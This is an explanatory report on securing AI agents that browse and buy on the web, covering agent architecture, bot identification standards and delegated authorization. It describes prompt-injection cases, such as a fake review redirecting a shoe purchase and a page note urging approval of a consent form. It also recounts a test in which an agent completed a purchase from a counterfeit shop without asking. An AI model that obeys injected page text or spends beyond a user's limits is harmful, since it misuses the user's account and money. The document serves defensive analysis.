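# Securing AI agents that act on the open web: unsolved technical and legal questions

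## How a web agent works and what websites assume about visitors

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading and operating websites. It opens pages, follows links, types into forms, signs in to accounts and, in some products, makes purchases. Websites don't have to change to allow this, because the agent uses the same pages and buttons as a human visitor. But the security of those pages, and much of the law that applies to them, were developed for a person who looks at the screen and decides what to press.

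A web agent's work involves four parties. The user, a person or an organisation, gives the agent its task. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and the site operator runs the website. Third parties are everyone else whose content or code appears on the page, such as advertisers, payment companies and customers who post reviews. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. Some of these bring in further third parties, so a site operator does not always know whose content or code appears on its pages.

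Suppose a user asks an agent to buy size 42 running shoes for under $120. The agent reaches a shop page that contains the shop's description and price, customer reviews, an advertisement and a payment form from a payment company. A human shopper can tell these apart at a glance. The agent's view of the page makes them harder to tell apart, and much of what follows depends on this difficulty.

### Who uses web agents

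Web agents reached a mass audience in 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Other providers have put agents into browsers that people already use. In July, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that OpenAI was closing its browser, Atlas, and moving some of its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Since 15 October, the extension has been able to fill in forms and send messages in the user's open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Google sells a similar Chrome feature, auto browse, which it extended to a cheaper subscription in the US and India in December (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse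 feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, and Perplexity offers its own browser, Comet.

So far, these agents browse products far more than they buy them. In *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, Rijo (2026) reports October figures from HUMAN, a security firm that counts agent requests to the websites it protects. Product and search pages received 85% of requests and checkouts 1.9%, though the number of checkout requests roughly doubled within the month. Muse sent 59% of all requests, three OpenAI products about 30% and Comet 3.6%. These shares cover only HUMAN's client sites and count requests rather than users, so they overstate the use of agents that load many pages per task.

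### The loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program code around the model. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes their work as a loop, with the user's instruction given once at the start. The harness converts the current page into something the model can process. The model returns one or more actions, such as navigate, click, type or finish, and the harness performs them in a browser. The harness then converts the resulting page, and the loop repeats until the model returns "finish".

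The converted page is text, a screenshot or both. The harness can take the text from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of every element on the page, or from the accessibility tree, a condensed version that browsers maintain for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The harness numbers each element, the model returns something like "click 1582", and the harness clicks that element. With a screenshot, the model returns the coordinates of a point on the screen.

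Neither view is complete. The accessibility tree omits some controls or lists them in a confusing order, so many designs combine it with screenshots. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that a screenshot agent may have to scroll before it can choose a button further down the page, while a text agent may consider that button at once. The text agent may also read words that human visitors can't see, because hidden content can still be in the markup.

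A web page can change after the model has chosen an action and before the harness performs it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this weakness. People misclick for the same reason when an advertisement loads late and pushes a button down the screen, but they usually notice the mistake.

### The user's browser or the provider's

A local agent works in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation recommends one such agent for tasks that need the user's existing login, on sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. When the user installs the extension, Chrome may ask for permission to let it "read and change all your data on all websites". OpenAI adds a narrower check, and by default the agent asks the user before it uses each new site. Chrome enforces only the broad permission, so the narrower check depends on OpenAI's software working as intended.

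A remote agent works in a browser on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that keeps its own cookies and cannot access the open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins on the user's device. The user signs in again through a separate form whose contents the model does not see, and the login persists for later tasks until it expires. Meta (2026) describes a similar design for its agent Muse, which has a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud for each user. The machine stores passwords so that Muse can use them without seeing them. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet.

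A web page that misleads a local agent could gain access to every account open in that browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, Parker (2025) singles out this combination of a local browser and logged-in sites as the severe case. A remote agent starts with no logins but accumulates them with use.

The two kinds also look different to the shop. Comet appears to a website as a browser and Claude's extension as ordinary Chrome, whereas ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, according to PPC Land. Where the browser runs also bears on whether the law treats the visitor as a customer with an unusual tool or as a company sending in its own machines, which is part of what Amazon and Perplexity have fought over in court.

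### What the browser does for a human visitor

The oldest of the relevant protections is the same-origin policy, which does not let code from one origin read or act on the content of another. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. An advertisement from another origin, in its own frame on the shoe page, therefore cannot read the shopping basket or press the "Buy" button.

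The agent reads across that boundary. Once the harness has turned the page into text, the advertisement and the checkout button appear in the same list, and Iqbal argues that the model cannot reliably tell who supplied each line. The advertiser's code still cannot press the button, but its text may lead the agent to press it. This is prompt injection, the placing of text in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *The Agent Clicks Approve* gives an example that spans two sites. The user asks only for a summary of a page. A note on that page mentions an access review that is holding up the work and recommends the default positive option on the next screen, which is a consent form from another origin. Brave, a browser company that Iqbal quotes, calls the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows such instructions. That fairly describes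 what the agent can do, though the policy still restrains scripts.

Customer reviews never had this protection, because the shop serves them from its own origin. Shops instead rely on sanitisation, which removes executable code from reviews but leaves plain English text unchanged.

After a user signs in, the site stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. The cookie handles authentication, which establishes who someone is. Authorization, which determines what they may do, is a separate decision, but most shops let any signed-in private customer place orders, change the delivery address and view past purchases. This works as long as the account holder is the person at the keyboard. An agent's requests carry the same cookie, which contains no information about the task the user gave the agent.

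The agent should be given much less authority. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of posting a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. For the shoes, the agent would be allowed to search the shop, order one pair in size 42 and pay less than $120. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it. Rules for an agent are also hard to write because it acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Save" might store a wish list or a new delivery address.

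An agent that has the user's full login and reads the user's instructions mixed with text from web pages can become what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger who writes a review cannot order anything on the user's account, but the review could lead the agent that reads it to place an order.

The remaining protections depend on a person paying attention. Browsers open pop-up windows only after user activation, meaning a recent click or key press. They ask the user before a site may use the camera or location, and they display the site's origin in the address bar so that an alert shopper can spot a fake. When a harness does the clicking, a click no longer shows that a person made a decision, and nobody may be looking at the address bar. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to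 buy an Apple Watch from a counterfeit Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

Providers have been rebuilding the human check inside their own products. Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase and either get permission or hand the last step to the user. The pause isn't guaranteed, because models make part of that judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome has a manual mode in which it asks before each action, but its side panel starts in a mode where Claude reviews its own actions and stops only when something needs approval. Approving every click saves the user little work, but with fewer checks the user depends on the model to recognise when approval matters. The shop can't tell from the click whether anyone approved it.

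*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, suggests treating an agent like a partially trusted human delegate, which means expecting some failures, limiting the agent's authority and being able to recover. People limit a delegate's authority when they send someone to a shop with cash and keep the bank card, but an agent on the web usually gets broader access than its task needs.

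### One purchase, and where it depends on trust

Here is the shoe purchase from arrival to aftermath, with the thing that someone has to take on trust at each point.

1. The agent opens the shop's website. The shop has to judge whether a person, a shopping agent or a data-collecting bot is behind the request and, if it is an agent, whose. A local agent may give it almost nothing to go on.

2. The agent signs in. The shop now has a valid login and assumes that the account holder sent this agent to make this purchase. It sees neither the instruction nor the $120 limit.

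3. The agent reads the product page. The shoes cost $112. One review states that size 42 is out of stock and that buyers should order through a link below. The user is trusting the model to treat this as a stranger's remark, which may be false, and to keep to the task.

4. To weigh that remark properly, the agent would need to know who wrote it. The review comes from the shop's origin and so does the price, so the origin alone cannot settle the matter. The agent has to rely on the page's layout and labels, or on some better record of authorship.

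5. The agent chooses a size and fills the basket. If the review has misled it, the user depends on whatever limits exist outside the model: which sites the agent may visit, which buttons it may press, how much it may spend.

6. The shop notices that the visitor is automated and blocks the checkout. OpenAI's help page concedes that each website ultimately decides whether to let its cloud browser in. As a matter of engineering that is true. Whether the law supports the shop against a customer who wants the agent there is a separate question, and both sides have been planning around an answer they may not get.

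7. Suppose the shop lets the agent through. It completes the payment form and presses "Buy". The total, with delivery, is $121. The shop and the payment company assume that the click binds the user, who asked for shoes under $120 and did not mention delivery.

8. The wrong pair arrives and the user disputes the order. The shop's log shows an ordinary session under the user's account. What the agent read, and why it chose as it did, may appear only in the provider's records, and these vary a good deal: Meta promises Muse users a complete audit trail, while OpenAI states that it keeps no separate complete record of what the Codex extension does in Chrome. Each side has to believe a log that someone else holds.

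9. The saved card turns out to belong to the user's sister. She gave the agent no task and accepted no terms from its provider. If she cannot get the money back from the shop or her bank, she depends on the law to decide whether the user, the agent provider or the site operator owes it to her.

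## Identifying the agent to the website

When the agent opens the page for the running shoes, the shop has to decide what kind of visitor it has. That decision affects how many requests the shop allows, what it puts on the page and whether it shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites have long been able to recognise automated visitors that are willing to identify themselves, but the existing methods work badly for web agents.

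### Why the old signals fail

With each request, every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. Any program can send any string, so a scraper can copy the name of a well-known search crawler. The string also affects how sites display their pages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages work properly. As a result, many agents send the same generic string as a human visitor's browser, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

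IP addresses, the numeric addresses from which requests arrive, are harder to fake. But remote agents often run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses are shared with other customers or later reassigned to them. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, often indefinitely, and that visitors blocked by mistake aren't told why or how to fix it. It also notes that a provider that moves to new addresses loses the reputation it had built on the old ones. The provider could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major call this expensive and slow. A local agent has a different problem, because its requests come from the user's own connection, mixed with the household's other traffic.

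A provider could instead agree on a password with each shop, which works for a few business partners. But an agent that may visit any shop on the web would need thousands of these agreements, and a password becomes harder to change and more likely to leak as more sites hold it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The provider keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a public key, which can only check them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is preparing the protocol. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026, history page). Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

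The protocol has four steps:

1. The provider publishes its public keys in a short file, the key directory, at an HTTPS address.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a text from selected parts of the request and signs it with the private key.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the address of the directory.
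4. The shop fetches the directory, finds the right key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature. It stores the keys, so later requests need no fetch.

Suppose the provider's directory is at agent.example, and the agent opens the shoe page at shop.example at noon UTC on 5 December 2026. The signed request could contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
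|---|---|---|
| Authority (covered) | shop.example | Ties the signature to this shop |
| Method (covered) | GET | Ties it to reading a page, as opposed to submitting a form |
| Path (covered) | /running-shoes/42 | Ties it to one page |
| Signature-Agent (covered) | agent.example | Tells the shop where to find the keys |
| Created | 1796472000 | Noon, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Expires | 1796472060 | One minute later |
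| Key identifier | A 43-character fingerprint | Selects one public key from the directory |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as belonging to this protocol |
| Signature | A string of encoded bytes | The result of signing all of the above |

The draft requires a signature to cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the authority or the full page address. Covering the method and path is optional, but a signature that covers only the shop's name works for any page and any form sent to that shop until it expires. Anyone who obtains a copy, for instance from a proxy that handled the request, can attach it to their own requests, which is called replay. The thief could not order shoes on the user's account without the login cookie, but could scrape the shop in the provider's name and get the provider blocked.

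The signature in the table would not protect an order form either. Someone able to alter the form between the agent and the shop could change size 42 to 41, or the delivery address, and the signature would remain valid. To prevent this, the agent has to add a digest, a short fingerprint of the form's contents, and sign that too. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only read pages. A web agent also sends few of its requests to a checkout, but it uses those requests to spend money.

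Short expiry times limit replay, and the draft recommends at most 24 hours. A shop can also ask for a nonce, a random value that it accepts only once. In July, Singh (2026) reported in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that none of the verifiers he had observed checked nonces for replay. In his own software, signatures expire after 60 seconds. Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, warned on an IETF mailing list in October that the signatures might be too weak for this use. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copy useless on any other connection. The September draft does not require this and works only with the request itself, so that a signature can pass through the proxies in front of many sites.

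Providers also need to replace their keys from time to time. A provider adds the new key to the directory and removes the old one once it expires. The shop recognises the provider by the directory's address, so the provider keeps its reputation when its keys change. A stolen key is harder to handle because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The provider can delete the key from its directory, but each shop may go on accepting it until its stored copy expires, which takes a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory.

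### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised. An agent can also abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. The shop can conclude from a signature by agent.example that it is dealing with the same party as last week, but not that a customer asked this agent to buy shoes. Proving the customer's request would take a credential from the user, which the protocol leaves to others.

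Even this limited conclusion holds only if the shop keeps track of which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker sends a properly signed request from attacker.example, and the shop stores the attacker's key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives the provider's address, agent.example. A shop that looks up the key without checking its address would accept the request as the provider's. The provider could not detect this, because the shop never contacts the provider's directory. The draft therefore requires shops to store each key together with its address.

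A signature also doesn't show that an AI system is involved, since an ordinary script can sign requests too. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, looked for evidence that a language model is taking part. One of their methods is a reverse CAPTCHA, in which a program fills a story template with random names and values and asks a question about the result. The question should be easy for a language model and hard for a simple script. Eight models reached an overall accuracy of 96.5% on 100 such challenges, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). But a spammer could use a cheap model to answer the challenge and a script for everything else, so the test makes abuse more expensive without preventing it.

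The other method classifies visitors by their behaviour. Twelve people, six bots and three agents made 720 visits to carry out three shopping tasks. Four classifiers sorted the visitors into people, bots and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they had not been trained on.

Behaviour matters because most requests are unsigned, and the shop can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. *Whose Agent Are You?* tested whether a site can recognise agents without their cooperation, using the timing of requests, details of the encrypted connection, headers and behaviour on the page. A simple classifier needed only four features to tell apart six types of agent, human users and traditional crawlers without an error. Some agents were recognisable by small mistakes: those built with AutoGen sent inconsistent user-agent strings, and Browser Use broke the rules for headers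 in which a browser describes the context of a request. Developers can correct such mistakes once they know about them, so the perfect accuracy in this small experiment may not last. A fingerprint also identifies only the software, so the shop still has nobody to contact when something goes wrong.

### Cards, registries and reputation

Under several proposals, the shop would learn more about the party behind an address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes an agent card, a file in which a provider can give the agent's name, a contact address, its keys and the number of requests to expect. One field marks the agent as a "fetcher", which acts when a user asks, or a "crawler", which scans sites on its own. The shoe agent would be a fetcher. A registry is a list of links to such cards, and anyone can publish a registry, even as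 a file on a public server.

The provider writes its own card, and nearly every field is optional. A registry is therefore only as reliable as the checks its operator makes, and the proposal doesn't prescribe any. Singh, who runs a service that publishes keys for small operators, wants such services to disclose how they check their customers. He also warns against customers sharing a directory, because at least one widely used verification programme treats all keys in a directory as belonging to a single agent, so one badly behaved customer could damage the standing of the others. He proposes giving each customer a separate address.

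Reputation would give operators a reason to behave honestly over time, but the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter excludes tracking or assigning it, so each site, or the security company it employs, has to keep its own records. This is difficult because operators can easily change addresses. If sites trust new addresses by default, a blocked operator can register another one, but distrusting them puts every new provider at a disadvantage against companies such as Google and OpenAI.

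A large provider's signature also covers many agents. If one of Muse's agents floods a shop with requests, blocking Meta's address would shut out all the others. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, linked to information that others could consult before dealing with that instance. With such an identifier, the shop could block only the agent that flooded it.

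It is not obvious what an agent's identifier should refer to. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent as configured with its instructions and tools, the running copy, and the authority that a user has delegated to it. Thousands of copies with the same configuration can run at once. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that an identifier belongs to only one copy unless the identifier is tied to particular hardware. They add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so even with a reliable identifier, a website can't predict what the agent will do next.

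Instance identifiers also create a privacy problem. If an agent works for one person and uses the same identifier at every shop, the shops can track that person across the web. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to individuals and recommend keys that represent a company or a role, although their advice is not binding. Using a different identifier at each shop would prevent most of this tracking, but shops could then no longer warn each other about a particular agent.

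### The dispute over identification

Site operators have practical reasons to want bots to identify themselves. Automated visitors made up about 30% of web traffic, according to a presentation in the IETF (2025) minutes of a July meeting in Madrid. Nottingham writes that sites hope to limit heavy traffic, choose which bots to admit, serve them different content, audit their behaviour and keep them out of visitor statistics. He reports little opposition to limits on heavy traffic. A site can enforce these by counting a bot's requests, without knowing who it belongs to. The disputed uses are those that treat visitors differently because of who they are.

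Participants pressed these objections at the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal. The IETF (2025) minutes record that Eric Rescorla, a longtime contributor to internet security standards, wanted to preserve anonymous browsing and concentrate on protecting sites from heavy traffic. Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation that runs a bot and wants to see the price an anonymous human would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it a different price or turn it away. Nottingham later noted anecdotal evidence that sites already withhold prices from bots they don't trust.

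Gillmor also predicted that sites would keep blocking bots, that bots would keep evading the blocks, and that Web Bot Auth would mainly create a fast lane for providers with money. Nottingham acknowledged that reputations built up over time could favour established bots. Cloudflare's position adds to the concern about gatekeepers. The company checks signatures for the sites it protects and runs its own programmes for recognised bots and agents, and its employees helped write both the signature draft and the registry proposal. Meunier, however, told the meeting that the work was also meant to get bots fair access to the web, and Nottingham wrote that some bots belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit.

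In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed an alternative that would let sites limit each bot without learning which bot it is. The provider registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy, such as being a registered company or paying a fee. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement. On its first visit to the shop, the agent proves that it holds an endorsement from the anchor and has not already used it at this shop in the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. In return it receives a credential good for a limited amount of use. The shop can cut the agent off at the limit, but can't use the credential to tell which of the anchor's members it belongs to or to link one visit to the next.

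This design rules out allow lists, deny lists and audits of individual bots. If registration is cheap, one operator can collect many credentials. The design also works best with few anchors, or at least few policies, and those anchors could themselves become gatekeepers. It would not solve Gillmor's problem, because a shop could still tell that a bot had presented the credential and show the bot a different price. Rescorla and Barnes describe the design as early work that has not yet had a significant security analysis. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave each design 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). Six weeks later the group adopted the signature draft.

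Signing also gives every shop a reliable way to block a provider's agent, while a competitor's agent that looks like ordinary Chrome may get through. Amazon has alleged in court that Comet hides this way. *FP-Agent* describes voluntary schemes as ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves. A provider gains from signing only if shops treat signed agents better than anonymous visitors, and the draft leaves that decision to each shop.

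### Declaring a purpose

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose to change that decision, on the principle that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. An agent would declare whom it represents, the scale at which it operates and its purpose, without having to prove its full identity. The shoe agent's request might contain headers stating that it acts for an anonymous user, for personal use, at the free rate. A company collecting text to train a model would declare "training", and the site could ask it for a licence. Sites would limit the rate of agent requests by default and block only harmful behaviour.

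Bandara and colleagues say that sites block indiscriminately because they cannot tell one kind of automated visitor from another. They cite Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default, and its figures from the middle of that year. Anthropic's crawler was then fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, compared with about 14 for Google's search crawler. These figures explain why publishers block crawlers, but they have little relevance to an agent that visits a shop to buy a pair of shoes.

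The proposal relies on agents to be honest, and a training crawler could declare personal use as easily as the shoe agent could. Meunier and Major remark that signed statements of this kind are "only worth as much as the party making them". Bandara and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want agents to sign the headers and sites to check the signatures against a registry of operators, which would bring back much of the identification the proposal was meant to avoid. A signature would show who made the declaration, but the site would still have to watch the agent's behaviour to find out whether the declaration was true.

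Under the proposal's default rule, a site can count requests and slow down heavy users regardless of what they declare about themselves, which is close to what Rescorla and Cooper wanted in Montréal. An agent that buys one pair of shoes would stay far below any reasonable limit. The sale would then depend on whether the shop is willing to serve agents at all, which a header can't determine.

### Adoption so far

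Several companies support Web Bot Auth, but figures on its use are harder to find. OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests. In a March blog post, *web-bot-auth*, Elimelech (2026) also names Amazon's web firewall and Akamai, a large content delivery company, as users. Meunier and Major list software for signing and checking requests, including add-ons for the Apache and Caddy web servers, but give no traffic counts.

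Existing systems do not all follow the same version. Singh reported in July that at least one major verifier accepted only an older form of the Signature-Agent header. The September draft requires the newer form, so an agent that follows the draft could fail the check at any site that relies on such a verifier.

The standard is also late. Under its charter, the group was due to submit the finished specification for approval in April 2026, but it adopted its first draft only in September. That draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The draft advises sites to keep their existing checks during the transition and to treat a signature they can't verify as one signal among several.

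## Proving whom the agent acts for

The agent has to sign in to the shop before it can use the customer's saved address and card. A provider's signature, if there is one, shows which company runs the agent. The shop also needs to know which customer sent the agent and what that customer allowed.

### Borrowing the user's login

Agents usually sign in as the user. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards agency, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" but notes that people now commonly give agents their logins. Even if the provider hides the password from the model, the signed-in agent can still do everything the user can, and the user can't give a shop a limit to enforce.

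Stopping the agent is also clumsy because it has no access of its own for the shop to revoke. On sites that list open sessions, a remote agent may appear as another device. A local agent shares the user's session, so the shop can't block it without signing out the user too.

If the user later disputes the order, the shop's records don't show whether the user or the agent placed it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a sign-in standards body, calls it impersonation when an agent's actions can't be distinguished from the user's, and argues for explicit delegation instead. NIST considers this gap especially serious for payments and health data, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

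A site can also overestimate the abilities of an agent that uses a person's login. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a doctor whose agent signs in to a patient portal. The portal treats the agent as if it were the doctor and provides the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person watch the video.

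### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. A shoe shop that wanted to offer this would need an API, which is an interface for programs, and an authorization server, which issues permissions. The purchase would then go as follows:

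1. The agent provider registers its software with the shop and receives an identifier.
2. The software sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes, and here they might be "read catalogue" and "place orders".
3. The user signs in on the shop's own page, so the agent never handles the password. A consent screen lists the scopes, and the user approves or refuses.
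4. The shop sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission. Under OAuth 2.1, a draft update, the software must also prove that it started the request, so that a thief can't use an intercepted code.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The shop checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the request. With these two scopes, the agent could order shoes but couldn't change the account's delivery address.
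6. The token expires, often within an hour. The software may also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens until the user or the shop withdraws the permission.

The shop can now cancel the agent's access without affecting the user's own, and can record which software placed an order. But permission to "place orders" doesn't limit their price or size. NIST warns that moving to modern protocols doesn't automatically narrow an agent's access, and points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software request permission in much finer detail.

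An ordinary access token can also be stolen, and it works for anyone who holds it. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need both.

The larger difficulty is that OAuth protects APIs, while web agents click through pages made for people. South writes that agents of this kind bypass "all traditional API-based authorization controls". To use OAuth with them, the shop would have to build an API or change its website to accept tokens from a browser. But web agents are attractive partly because they work on sites that have done neither.

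### Three tokens for one pair of shoes

An ordinary OAuth token shows that some software is allowed to use an account. South and colleagues want an online shop to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user permitted this specific action.

One design extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another company, such as Google. The user signs in with that company, called the identity provider, and registers the agent there, though the agent provider's software could handle the registration in the background. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the user's own ID token and to another token that describes the agent.

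For the shoes, with an invented identity provider at id.example, the tokens might contain the following:

| Token | Contents in plain form | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | "id.example confirms that user 7F3A signed in at noon on 5 December 2026. Valid for one hour." | An identity provider that the shop trusts knows this user, and the sign-in is recent |
| Agent-ID token | "This is agent 58C1, an AI agent from agent.example. It reads text and images but not video." | The visitor presents itself as an AI agent, from a named provider and with stated limitations |
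| Delegation token | "User 7F3A allows agent 58C1 to place one order at shop.example for one pair of running shoes, size 42, to the saved address, for at most $120 with delivery. Valid until 1 p.m. Check id.example for cancellation. Signed, user 7F3A." | The user signed these limits, the user and agent match the other two tokens, and the permission is still in force |

Suppose the agent now orders the $112 pair, and delivery brings the total to $121. The shop verifies the signatures, compares the order with the delegation token and refuses the sale. It would also refuse an order for size 41 or one with a new delivery address. Ordinary program code runs these checks, so a persuasive sentence in a review can't change the result.

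The shop can't check whether the agent chose well. If a false review leads the agent to an uncomfortable pair in size 42 for $105, delivery included, the order passes every test. The tokens also rely on the shop to enforce the user's limits. South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an outside party for enforcement makes its reliability critical, and the shop earns more when the customer spends more. A signed limit would at least give the user evidence in a dispute.

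The OpenID paper describes a more compact form, in which a single access token identifies both the user and the agent. The user appears in one field, usually "sub" (subject), and the agent in another, such as "act" (actor). A shop that records both fields can tell the agent's orders from the user's own.

South and colleagues note that their design may require the user to sign in separately to each service, as people do when they set up a new email program. They also note that the identity provider takes part in every sign-in, so it could track which services the agent visits. Separate pseudonyms for each shop wouldn't prevent this, because the identity provider would know them all.

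An alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the user's software stores and presents directly. The shop can check it without always contacting a central provider, and the user can reveal only the parts the shop needs. However, developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, including renewal and cancellation. South and colleagues expect combinations of the two to be the most practical.

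### Turning a request into a rule

The delegation token in the example contains details that the user never typed. The user wrote "Buy size 42 running shoes for under $120" but didn't mention delivery, how many orders the agent may place or which address it should use. Somebody has to fill these in before a shop can enforce them.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. "Buy running shoes" is a task, while a web address, a database or a saved card is a resource. Existing policy languages are good at limiting resources, because a program can check each request against a list of them. They are poorly suited to open-ended tasks, and their rules grow long when many actions are possible. Plain language is more flexible, but South and colleagues consider it too imprecise to be a security rule by itself.

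Under one proposal, a language model translates the user's words into a structured rule, the user corrects and approves the rule, and ordinary software enforces it. The rule still applies if the agent later misunderstands the task or a web page misleads it.

However, South and colleagues warn that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in long rules, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing a broader rule than the user intended. Keeping the translation separate from the agent's other conversations makes such an attack less likely. In the shoe example, the agent provider could have the model write the rule before the agent opens any web page, when no reviewer's text has reached the model. But the user may not know yet which shop will have the shoes, so the rule would have to cover shops that nobody has chosen.

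Shops would also have to interpret the rule the same way. They may disagree on whether trail shoes count as running shoes, and an American shop may not use size 42. They would also have to agree on how to apply a $120 limit to tax, delivery and foreign currency. South and colleagues list standard scope definitions for common agent tasks as a topic for further research. Without standard definitions, each shop would write its own, and every agent provider would have to support thousands of versions.

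Asking the user whenever something is unclear would avoid some of these problems, but users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks that bombard people with login prompts until they approve one just to make them stop. South expects people to have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve one by one.

The OpenID paper therefore suggests approving routine actions by rule and contacting the user only about unusual ones. Under the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard, a request for approval can go to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. For the $121 order, the message could give the shop, the total and the reason for asking. This would work well for an overrun of one dollar, but deciding in general which actions are unusual enough to ask about is harder. South and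 colleagues point out that a wrong classification leads either to needless prompts or to a serious action that nobody reviews.

### Passing authority to a second agent

The shoe agent might ask a second agent, from another company, to compare prices. That agent needs to read the shop's prices for this customer, but not to place orders. Its authority should be narrower than the shoe agent's, and it should have no way to widen that authority. Identity specialists call this scope attenuation.

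The OpenID paper describes two approaches. In the first, OAuth Token Exchange, the shoe agent asks the authorization server for a weaker token and gives it to the price agent. The server can apply its own policy and later cancel the token, but each handover takes extra time because it requires a request to the server.

Other token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. One of them, the macaroon, relies on a keyed hash, a function H that combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key and the text can compute the code, but working back from the code to the key is infeasible in practice. Suppose the shop has a secret key K:

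- The shop computes T0 = H(K, "account of user 7F3A") and gives T0 to the user's software.
- The user's software computes T1 = H(T0, "orders up to $120") and gives T1 to the shoe agent.
- The shoe agent computes T2 = H(T1, "read prices only") and gives T2 to the price agent.

The three texts are sent with the code. When the price agent presents T2, the shop recalculates T2 from K and checks that the request meets every condition. The price agent can add another condition but can't remove the last one, because it would need T1, which it can't calculate from T2.

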